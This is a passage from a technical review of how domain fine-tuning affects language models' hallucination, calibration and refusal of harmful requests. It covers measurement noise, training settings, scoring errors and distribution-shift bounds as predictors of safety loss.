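$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. A random identifier overlaps with Milan much less.

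The researchers measured this overlap before fine-tuning, and it ranked the four sets of names in the same order as the damage. This is encouraging for forecasting. But new facts did more harm when they were closer to what the model had already learned, so a forecast that assumed more distant facts do more damage would have ranked the four sets backwards.

A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned the new facts. A model can therefore learn new facts without losing much of what it knew, and a forecast needs to account for such safeguards in the training recipe.

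*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that most of this earlier evidence comes from short factual questions that models answer from memory. But Kaplan and colleagues also saw a smaller effect with Alpaca, where factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak but only 2.6 points from its level before training.

### How to measure calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups a model's answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences:

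$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

$N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 100 questions about drugs.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
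| 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.10$. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third, but ECE does not measure the direction of the error or whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence does not help a pharmacist decide which answers to check. AUROC can measure that separation, and here it is the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one.

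### Familiar data and overconfidence

Familiar data can worsen calibration, even though it looks safe in the experiments on hallucination. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted questions into known and unknown with the method of Gekhman and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on six equally large sets of elementary science questions, ranging from all unknown to all known. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the share of known questions, both on new questions of the same kind and on two other tests. Replacing even a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones raised ECE.

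The training curves suggest why. When the model trained on known questions, accuracy leveled off after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising, because assigning more probability to an answer the model already gets right still lowers the training loss. Its average confidence ended above 85% even on wrong answers. When the model trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, confidence also separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77.

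The pattern held in three other models, in full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, and on MedMCQA with the answer options removed, so it is unlikely to be specific to one dataset. However, deleting known questions from an ordinary corpus did not reliably improve calibration. Removing 25% of them improved it on one science dataset and worsened it on another.

*BaseCal* (2026) lists other explanations for overconfidence after training, including reward bias, preference collapse and catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier learning), alongside overlap with pretraining data. The first two concern training on rewards or preferences, so forgetting and overlap are the more likely causes in supervised specialization.

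### Does familiarity push honesty and calibration in opposite directions?

These findings suggest that unfamiliar data makes a model hallucinate more but improves its calibration, while familiar data does the reverse. If so, a single measure of familiarity could predict damage to both behaviors only if its sign were reversed for one of them.

Both findings can be true because overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. Training on familiar questions can increase it by raising confidence, while training on unfamiliar facts can increase it by lowering accuracy on facts the model already knew.

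Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on questions about 200 invented authors, so the material was entirely new to the model. Accuracy on this material rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but the model's TruthfulQA score fell by 13.9 points. Its accuracy on HaluEval, which tests whether it can spot a hallucinated answer next to a correct one, fell by 9.8 points. The Brier score of its stated confidence worsened by 0.147, which shows that training on unfamiliar data does not always improve calibration.

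Lost accuracy could account for much of the rise in the Brier score. If the model always stated 90% confidence, its squared error would be 0.01 when it was right and 0.81 when it was wrong. Losing 13.9 points of accuracy would then add about 0.11 to the score, three quarters of the actual rise.

But lost accuracy cannot fully explain the worse Brier score. Prashant and colleagues also trained the model with a schedule that lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. The model learned the new material equally well, and its TruthfulQA score fell by only 2.6 points. Its Brier score still worsened by 9.1 points, although the same calculation would predict about 2. The model's stated confidence had probably become less reliable independently of the lost accuracy.

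So unfamiliar data does not always help calibration, and at least two differences between the experiments could explain why. Wang, Shi and colleagues computed confidence from the model's output probabilities, whereas Prashant and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues also used elementary science questions, which a model can often work out, and accuracy tended to improve as they removed known questions. Prashant and colleagues used details of an invented author's life, which a model can only memorize.

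None of these experiments varies familiarity within one corpus and measures both hallucination and stated confidence. Until one does, the evidence supports predicting only that familiar questions tend to inflate computed confidence and that memorizing many unfamiliar facts tends to damage truthfulness. It does not show that unfamiliar data is generally good for calibration.

### Training on confidence itself

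Fine-tuning can also improve calibration if the training answers include suitable levels of confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, had a model answer each training question several times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. They converted this frequency into a confidence level that matched the model's accuracy, then trained the model to give its most common answer with that confidence.

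For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, expected calibration error (ECE) on new questions from GSM8K fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy barely changed, so the model had become better at judging its answers. After training on a mixture of academic, math and trivia questions, its ECE also fell in two fields outside the mixture, from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones. ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA, although the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better there as well as on the medical and legal questions.

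Also training the model to compare its confidence on pairs of questions reduced ECE to 0.15 in both medicine and law. On TruthfulQA, ECE was 0.13, still worse than before training.

These results are a problem for forecasts based on subject matter. Adding a confidence level to each answer in GSM8K hardly changes the corpus's topic or vocabulary, but it can greatly change how training on it affects calibration.

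## How much of the measured loss comes from noise and training settings?

Researchers score a forecast against a measured loss, and that measurement contains error. Suppose two corpora do the same damage on average, but in a single training run on each, one scores four points worse by chance. A forecaster who correctly predicted a tie would look wrong. Random variation between runs therefore limits how well even a predictor that gets every average right can score.

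A forecaster can know training settings such as the learning rate in advance, so their effects aren't noise. But researchers who train on two corpora at different learning rates can easily mistake the effect of the rate for an effect of the corpus.

### Repeating the same experiment

Fraser and colleagues measured how much results vary between training runs that don't differ in any important way. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca, repeating every run with five random seeds. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench after each of five passes over the data.

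In the most extreme case, Llama's harmfulness score (the share of unsafe instructions it fulfilled) after four passes over Dolly was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The researchers also tested individual models five times each at a temperature of 0.7, at which a model chooses its words partly at random. The scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned Llama model refused to insult Asian students in one test and wrote the insults in another.

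Fine-tuning still raised harmfulness substantially for both models and both datasets, so noise alone doesn't explain the loss. Noise mainly makes it harder to tell which dataset raised harmfulness more.

Verdicts on individual prompts are less stable than the overall score. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four general models, using 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Depending on the model, the verdict (refused, partly answered or answered) changed across the combinations for 18% to 28% of the prompts. It still changed for 5% to 12% of them at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. Larsen attributes these remaining changes to small differences in the computation and to inconsistent judging.

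Most of these changes cancel out in an average. Even if the outcomes on a quarter of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts were independent coin flips, the attack success rate (ASR) would have a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. Random wording therefore probably explains little of the nine-point gap between the two Llama seeds, and most of the gap likely arose during training.

A developer can't detect this variation from the training loss. Paramkusham used three seeds, and the standard deviation of the loss on held-out domain text was below 0.002 in nearly every configuration, while the ASR of models trained in the ordinary way had a standard deviation of up to 4.3 points. Llama's ASR rose 1.7 points after legal training, with a standard deviation of 2.0, so the rise could easily be chance. Gemma's 10.3-point rise after healthcare training, with a standard deviation of 3.3, is much harder to attribute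 to chance. TruthfulQA scores had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points, which makes truthfulness a less noisy target for a forecast.

Attempts to protect safety can make results vary much more between seeds. When Paramkusham mixed preferred replies from HH-RLHF into the finance data, Gemma's ASR was 2% with one seed, 15% with another and 69.5% with the third, so a single run could not reliably show how well that recipe protects safety.

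Noise also varies by behavior, so a noise estimate for one safety score can't simply be reused for another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training refusal in Qwen3-8B. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 points, but the rate of refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous differed by up to 8 points.

### Learning rate and batch size

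Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the loss often comes from poor training settings rather than an inherent conflict between safety and learning. They trained Llama-2 7B Chat on Dolly while varying the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). The best settings they found gave an ASR of 4.6%, compared with 16.0% for their standard settings, and a slightly better score on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction following. On Alpaca, better settings reduced ASR from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score was slightly worse.

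Some of this improvement comes from the model becoming more cautious in general. With the best settings for Dolly, it did worse on harmless requests that resemble attacks, scoring 74.8% instead of 80.5%. The researchers also found these settings by trial and error while measuring the attack success rate, and a developer who tracks only task performance may well choose different ones.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *DataRx* that this is likely. They used LoRA to train three models on seven tasks at learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The higher rate substantially increased the safety loss for all three models on most tasks. It also generally improved task accuracy, so a developer would have a good reason to pick it.

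These results may help explain why Eiras and colleagues found no drop in refusals on Harmful Instructions after training on mathematics or multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Eiras and colleagues used low learning rates and models with strong initial safety. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, Mistral 7B became substantially less safe even at the lower learning rate, but it had answered 65.5% of the DirectHarm4 prompts before training.

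However, scoring could account for part of the difference. Three of the seven tasks use multiple-choice questions, and Zhang and colleagues judged the answers with Llama Guard, which tends to label single-letter replies unsafe.

### Does the loss survive gentler training?

Better training settings lowered the attack success rate (ASR) but did not bring it close to zero for every model. On AdvBench, Kim and colleagues reduced ASR from 63.5% to 13.3% for a Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3. Their comparison does not include scores from before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the remaining ASR reflects safety lost during fine-tuning.

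Some of the most dramatic results come from harsh training settings. Guo and colleagues saw Llama's score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fall from 68.6% to 55.0% after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. No developer would knowingly release that last model, so its attack success rate is weak evidence about ordinary specialization.

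LoRA training on the same 5,000 examples did much less damage to general ability, leaving MMLU at 65.3%, but this is the model whose ASR reached 44.8%. A model can keep most of its general ability and still lose much of its refusal behavior. The loss of refusal varies by model, since the same LoRA recipe raised the ASR of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the loss persists. Heimann and Jacob trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with five seeds. The model learned the task, with accuracy on the math problems rising from 58.2% to 68.4%, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 95.5% to 81.0%. That 14.5-point drop is far larger than the noise, which had a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

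They also changed how much each part of an answer counted in the training loss. The final answer is only about 5% of the tokens in a GSM8K solution, and the rest is reasoning. Giving the two parts equal total weight raised the refusal rate after training to 85.7% and left math accuracy almost unchanged at 67.4%. Refusal was higher with all five seeds, although the corpus was identical.

Poor settings therefore explain a good deal of the loss in some experiments, but not all of it.

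### Prompt templates

The measured loss can depend heavily on the prompt template, which is the fixed text around the user's input. A template can include markers that show where the input begins and ends, and a safety prompt that tells the model to be helpful but safe. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 7B Chat on GSM8K with each of five templates and tested every resulting model with all five. The table shows four of the 25 combinations.

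| Training template | Test template | ASR before training (%) | ASR after training (%) | Math accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Plain chat | 2.8 | 11.0 | 33.4 |
| Chat with safety prompt | Chat with safety prompt | 0.0 | 18.1 | 33.5 |
| Plain chat | Chat with safety prompt | 0.0 | 1.1 | 30.0 |
| Chat with safety prompt | Alpaca's text format | 16.3 | 63.0 | 29.3 |

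Using a safety prompt in both training and testing gave a higher attack success rate (ASR) than using none. Adding the prompt only at test time nearly eliminated the safety loss but lowered math accuracy by about three points. Across all 25 combinations of training and test prompts, ASR ranged from 0.1% to 63.0%, while the standard deviation across three seeds never exceeded 4.2 points.

These ASRs come from DirectHarm4, which the researchers built from four categories of request that fine-tuned models often answer. On AdvBench, an easier test, the model in the first row had an ASR of only 0.3%, so testing only on AdvBench would have missed almost all of the loss.

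The choice of test may also explain a disagreement about instruction data. Kim and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% after training on ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed answers, and concluded that some instruction datasets carry no safety risk. Lyu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the similar OpenOrca data, using the plain chat template. In a single run, the trained model's ASR was 2.1% on AdvBench but 36.3% on DirectHarm4.

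### Counting refusals

The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported that legal training raised Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate from 13.0% to 70.2%. But the scoring program searched for refusal phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the fine-tuned model often used a curly one, so the program counted those refusals as harmful answers. After Paramkusham corrected the program, the rise was only 1.7 percentage points.

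The uncorrected ASR was too high with all three seeds (84.0%, 49.0% and 77.5%) because training had changed how the model punctuated its refusals. Averaging over more seeds would therefore not have revealed this error. A consistent error like this is worse for testing predictors than random noise, because a measure that detected curly apostrophes in a corpus might have seemed to forecast safety loss very well.

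The measured difference between two corpora can also depend on whether keyword matching or a model judge does the scoring. With the best settings that Kim and colleagues found, keyword matching gave Alpaca an ASR of 8.1%, nearly twice Dolly's 4.6%. But the average scores from a judge model that rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 were almost the same, at 1.340 for Alpaca and 1.338 for Dolly.

Model judges make errors too. Larsen had two judges label the same replies, and they agreed on 89% of them. Most replies were clear refusals, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62.

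### The highest correlation a predictor can reach

Suppose researchers train one model on many corpora with the same recipe. Let $T$ be the true loss from a corpus, meaning its average over all possible seeds, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of $T$ across corpora. A single run gives a measured loss $Y = T + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent of $T$. A perfect predictor forecasts $T$ exactly. Its correlation with the measured loss is

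$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T, Y)}{\operatorname{SD}(T)\,\operatorname{SD}(Y)} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

If the true loss and the noise both have a standard deviation of 3 points, the ceiling on a predictor's correlation with measured loss is $\sqrt{9/18}$, or 0.71. A predictor that correlates at 0.8 with the true loss would correlate at only about 0.57 with the measured loss. Averaging five seeds per corpus divides the noise variance by five and raises the ceiling to 0.91. In a small sample, a predictor can exceed the ceiling by luck.

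Noise affects yes-or-no forecasts in the same way. Suppose a corpus truly raises ASR by 9 points, just below the 10-point threshold for damage in the hospital example. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single run has a 37% chance of measuring a rise above the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the ceiling can differ between models. The table gives ASR, averaged over three tests, after training at the higher learning rate.

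| Corpus | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 31.0 | 15.6 | 90.3 |
| MATH (harder math) | 15.5 | 21.1 | 84.3 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 21.4 | 20.5 | 75.6 |
| WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning) | 16.5 | 21.1 | 77.1 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 14.9 | 17.5 | 74.6 |
| Magicoder (code) | 28.5 | 20.7 | 81.9 |
| DocBlocks (translation) | 14.0 | 16.9 | 67.5 |
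| **Standard deviation** | **6.9** | **2.3** | **7.4** |

The standard deviations in the last row include both real differences and noise, so their squares estimate $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. If the noise is 3 points, which is plausible given the other experiments, the ceiling is about 0.90 for Llama and 0.91 for Mistral. For Qwen, the spread is smaller than the assumed noise, so there may be no real differences among the seven corpora. Even with noise of 2 points, Qwen's ceiling would be only 0.50. A predictor could therefore fail on Qwen either because it is poor or because there is almost nothing to predict.

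Pooling the three models would instead overstate how well forecasts work. A forecaster who ignored the corpus and always predicted each model's average ASR would have a correlation of 0.98 with the 21 results, but only because Mistral is less safe than the other two models.

### What a fair test must hold fixed

To test whether a measure of a corpus predicts safety loss, researchers should change only the corpus. The starting model, training method, loss function, learning rate, batch size, and training and testing templates should stay the same, as should the sampling temperature, harmful prompts and judge. The number of training steps is easy to overlook. As Fraser and colleagues point out, a fixed number of passes through the data gives a larger corpus more steps, so a difference that seems to come from content may come from size.

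Each corpus needs several seeds to reduce noise and to estimate the ceiling. Researchers who want to cover more models or recipes can repeat the comparison for each one and report the correlations separately. A predictor that takes the recipe as an input should also beat a forecast that uses the model and recipe but ignores the corpus.

The test is also easier when the corpora are very different. Heimann and Jacob found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after training on GSM8K but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca with the same recipe. Noise of a few points hardly matters when the gap is that large. A hospital choosing between two sets of medical questions may face a much smaller gap, so a test should include corpora as similar as those a developer would compare.

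## What does distribution-shift theory say about forgotten safety behavior?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Theorems about it relate the size of that difference to the model's errors, so they might explain why a corpus far from the alignment data should do more damage than a near one. But the best-known theorem concerns a different problem, and the theorems closer to specialization either don't include the corpus or depend on the model after training.

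### Five measures of distance

KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of the probabilities that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ give to the same outcomes, averaged over $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero only when the distributions are equal, has no upper limit, and usually changes if $P$ and $Q$ trade places. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event $B$:

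$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \max_B |P(B)-Q(B)| = \tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Total variation runs from 0 to 1. Computing either it or KL divergence requires the probability of every outcome under both distributions, which nobody has for medical text. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that samples do not give accurate estimates of either measure without further assumptions. Two corpora rarely contain the same document, so comparing them document by document gives a total variation of 1 and an infinite KL divergence for almost any pair. Researchers instead compare coarser features, such as word frequencies, or use the probabilities that a language model assigns.

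The other three measures work from samples. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also needs a kernel, a function $k$ that is high for similar texts. If $x, x'$ come from one corpus and $y, y'$ from the other, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

It is large when texts resemble others from their own corpus much more than texts from the other one. Wasserstein distance needs a distance $d(x,y)$ between individual texts. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the texts of one corpus to turn it into the other:

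$$W(P,Q) = \min_\gamma\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,d(x,y),$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing texts from $P$ with texts from $Q$. For both measures, researchers usually turn each text into a vector first, so the result depends on what the vectors represent. Vectors that mostly encode subject matter give a distance between subjects.

Proxy A-distance measures how different two corpora are by training a classifier to tell which one a text comes from. If the classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of new texts, half from each corpus, the distance is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. A classifier could probably separate either radiology reports or court opinions from refusals by vocabulary alone. Both corpora would then score close to 2, so the measure could hardly rank them.

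### A bound for a model that meets new data

Ben-David and colleagues studied a model that learns in one domain and works in another. For example, a classifier might learn from book reviews whether a review is positive, and then judge reviews of clothes. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error rate of classifier $h$ in the source domain, where it trained, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate in the target domain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in a class $H$ satisfies

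$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

The distance $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ is estimated from $m'$ unlabeled texts from each domain. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree on some fraction of the texts in each domain, and the distance is twice the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of classifiers. Unlike total variation, it excludes differences between the domains that could not cause any classifier in $H$ to make an error. Proxy A-distance gives a rough lower estimate of it.

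The square-root term accounts for sampling error. It shrinks as $m'$ grows and increases with $d$, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class $H$ is. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error over both domains that any single classifier in $H$ can reach. If no classifier in $H$ does well in both, $\lambda$ is large, and the bound is weak even for very close domains.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that reaches $\lambda$. In the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target domain exceeds the rate in the source domain by at most half the distance. In the source domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

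In a test on Amazon product reviews with clothing as the target, more distant source domains led to more errors. The distance helped rank the source domains by error, but it couldn't usefully guarantee a limit on the error, because the distance from books or DVDs alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip.

### When training changes the model

Specialization reverses this problem. Training on the corpus $D$ turns a model $M$ that has already learned its safety behaviors into $M'$, which is then tested on prompts like those in the *old* data. If we call the corpus the source and the safety prompts the target, the bound still holds for $M'$, because it holds for every $h$. But $M$ doesn't appear in the bound, so the same limit would apply to a model that had never had alignment training, and the bound cannot describe forgetting. Its first term, the error of $M'$ on the corpus,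 is also unknown before training.

Asif and Amiri's protected model learned medicine nearly as well as the unprotected one and kept most of its refusals. A single model can therefore do well at both, so $\lambda$ is probably not the obstacle. Plain fine-tuning didn't produce such a model, and the bound has no term for the path training takes.

Shi and Wang (2023), in *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory*, adapt the bound to old data:

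$$\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(M') \le \varepsilon_{\text{new}}(M', M) + \tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H} + \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(M).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(M',M)$ is the share of new-domain inputs on which the two models disagree. If training barely changed the model's answers on the new data, and the old data is similar, its answers on the old data should also have changed little.

The form of this bound suits forgetting, but it gives little help with specialization. If a classifier can separate medical questions from harmful requests almost perfectly, half the distance is about 1, and the bound excludes almost nothing because no error rate can exceed 1. The disagreement may also be large, since fine-tuning is meant to change the model's answers on the corpus, and nobody can measure it before training. Shi and Wang could work with a quantity measured during training because they were designing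 a training method that keeps some old examples and adjusts itself as training goes on.

### Bounds written for safety

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove bounds for language models directly. Let $D_s$ be the distribution of prompts in the alignment data and $\mu_s$ the distribution of answers to them. They define the safety gap of a model as

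$$G_s = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s,\;y\sim \mu_s}\left[\log\mu_s(y\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

which is the average KL divergence from the alignment answers to the model's answers. It is zero when the model reproduces the alignment answers exactly.

In their main case, the developer cannot get the original alignment data and adds a substitute safety dataset with prompts $\hat D$ and answers $\hat\mu$. Training minimizes the loss on the corpus plus $w$ times the loss on the substitute. The safety gap is then at most of the order of

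$$\frac1w + \text{TV}(\hat D, D_s) + \mathbb{E}_{D_s}\text{TV}(\mu_s,\hat\mu) + \mathbb{E}_{D_s}D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_s\,\|\,\hat\mu).$$

The theorem assumes that training finds an exact minimum and that the model is flexible enough to represent the answers in all three datasets. It also assumes bounded log-probabilities. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so the constants hidden in this bound may be very large.

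All three mismatch terms compare the original safety data with the substitute data, and none includes the specialization corpus. The corpus enters the proof as a difference between two losses on it, but the proof replaces this difference with its largest possible value, which becomes the $1/w$ term. Ordinary specialization uses no substitute data, so $w$ is zero, $1/w$ is infinite, and the theorem places no limit on the damage.

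The corpus does appear in a companion theorem about how well the model learns its new task. If $\mu_f$ is the distribution of answers in the corpus, the shortfall on the task is at most

$$w\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both}} \hat D(x)\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\bigr),$$

where the sum covers prompts that occur in both datasets. If the safety data declines a prompt that the corpus answers, the model cannot satisfy both. The paper concludes that more overlap in prompts leads to less safety. That follows only indirectly, for instance if a developer lowers $w$ to recover task performance.

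The paper also covers training that keeps the weights within a distance $r$ of the aligned model. For any corpus, the safety gap then grows by at most $Lr$, where $L$ measures how steeply the safety loss can change near the aligned weights.

The experiments support the bound for substitute data, but they don't test refusal. Chen, Shen and colleagues trained a Llama-2 7B base model on Orca, which served as the alignment data, and measured the loss on Orca after fine-tuning. Their substitutes were two versions of Alpaca with identical prompts. The version with answers from GPT-4, which also wrote Orca's answers, preserved the Orca behavior better than the version with answers from an older OpenAI model.

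Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, extend this bound to substitute data that the aligned model writes itself. They prompt the model for safety-related questions and collect its answers. The divergence between the original data $C_s$ and the synthetic data $\hat C$ splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(C_s\,\|\,\hat C) = D_{\text{KL}}(D_s\,\|\,\hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{D_s}D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_s\,\|\,\pi_M).$$

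The first part is the difference in prompts. The second is the difference between the alignment answers and the model's own, which should be small if alignment training worked. Pinsker's inequality, $\text{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, then also limits the total variation terms. The researchers use a measure of semantic similarity, not a KL divergence, to infer that the difference in prompts is small. They could make this comparison only for OLMo2, because the developers of their other three models have not released their alignment data.

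The study fine-tuned each model on five tasks, with and without 10% synthetic data. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of unsafe answers across the tasks.

| Model | Corpus alone (% unsafe) | With synthetic safety data (% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8–9.2 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.0–50.6 | 12.3–14.9 |

The choice of task made much less difference with the synthetic data than without it, as one might expect from a bound with no term for the corpus. The bound does not apply without the synthetic data. The method also trains the model to replace some unsafe answers with refusals, which the theorem does not cover and which may account for part of the improvement.

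A substitute dataset can also make a model less safe. Adding BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama's average rate of unsafe answers from 6.3% to 31.6%. The increase is consistent with the mismatch terms, but the content of the BeaverTails answers could explain it equally well.

### Why an upper bound does not rank corpora

Suppose a theorem shows that attack success rate (ASR) rises by at most 60 points after training on drug leaflets and at most 30 points after training on billing questions. If the actual rises are 5 and 25 points, both bounds hold, but a developer who picked the corpus with the smaller upper bound would pick billing questions, which raise ASR more. Ranking corpora also requires lower bounds, or evidence that actual rises are usually close to the upper bounds.

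*TMS* (2026) proves a bound on how much fine-tuning can change a model's average score on any test scored from 0 to 1. The change is at most twice the total variation between the old and new models' answers, and so, by Pinsker's inequality, at most $2\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. If the KL divergence is 0.5 for a whole answer, the limit is 1, the largest change possible. An answer of 100 tokens reaches 0.5 with an average of 0.005 per token. The bound is useful for very small changes, because it shows that a model whose answers have hardly changed cannot have lost much safety. For larger changes, it does not rule out any outcome, including an improvement.

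Other bounds use the model's loss on the corpus, which a developer can measure before training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) bounds forgetting by the gap between the model's starting loss on the new data and the lowest loss it could reach. Prashant and colleagues show that the leading term in their bound on forgetting in one training step is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the current loss on the new data. Unlike a distance between two corpora, these bounds depend on the starting model, and the single-step bound also depends on the learning rate.

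But they don't rank corpora by damage either. The places that Kaplan and colleagues invented were all new to the model, so its starting loss was probably similar for each set. Yet the realistic names did about five times as much damage as the random identifiers.

### When more distance means less forgetting

A small example shows why forgetting need not increase with the distance between old and new inputs. Suppose a model's output is the inner product $\langle w, x\rangle$ of its weights $w$ and an input $x$. It has learned to output 1 for an old input $x_o$, using $w = x_o$. It then trains on a new input $x_n$, whose correct output is also 1. Both inputs have length 1. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

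The model first predicts $c$ for the new input, an error of $1-c$. The smallest change to the weights that corrects this is $(1-c)\,x_n$, and it shifts the prediction for the old input by

$$c\,(1-c).$$

Forgetting is zero when the old and new inputs are identical, because there is nothing to correct, and when they are unrelated, because the correction doesn't change the model's output on the old input. It is greatest halfway between, at $c = 0.5$.

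*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact formula for the expected forgetting in linear regression when the second task is a randomly rotated version of the first. If the model has far more parameters than it needs to fit the data, intermediate similarity between the tasks causes the most forgetting. If it has barely enough, more similarity always means less forgetting. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) cites several experiments with deep networks in which intermediate similarity also caused the most forgetting. Language models have a great many parameters, which suggests that they too forget most at intermediate similarity, but these proofs don't cover them.

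*Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2021) divides the similarity between tasks into the similarity of their inputs and the similarity of the rules that connect inputs to outputs. The paper's linear network can avoid forgetting when the inputs are dissimilar and the rules are similar. A single distance between two sets of questions and answers therefore combines differences in inputs, which protect old behavior, with differences in rules, which endanger it.

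The effect of distance can even depend on the training objective. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, model a learner as a mixture that produces old behavior with probability $\beta$ and new behavior otherwise. Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone minimizes the KL divergence from the new data to the learner. If the two behaviors never produce the same output, that divergence is

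$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta} + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}}),$$

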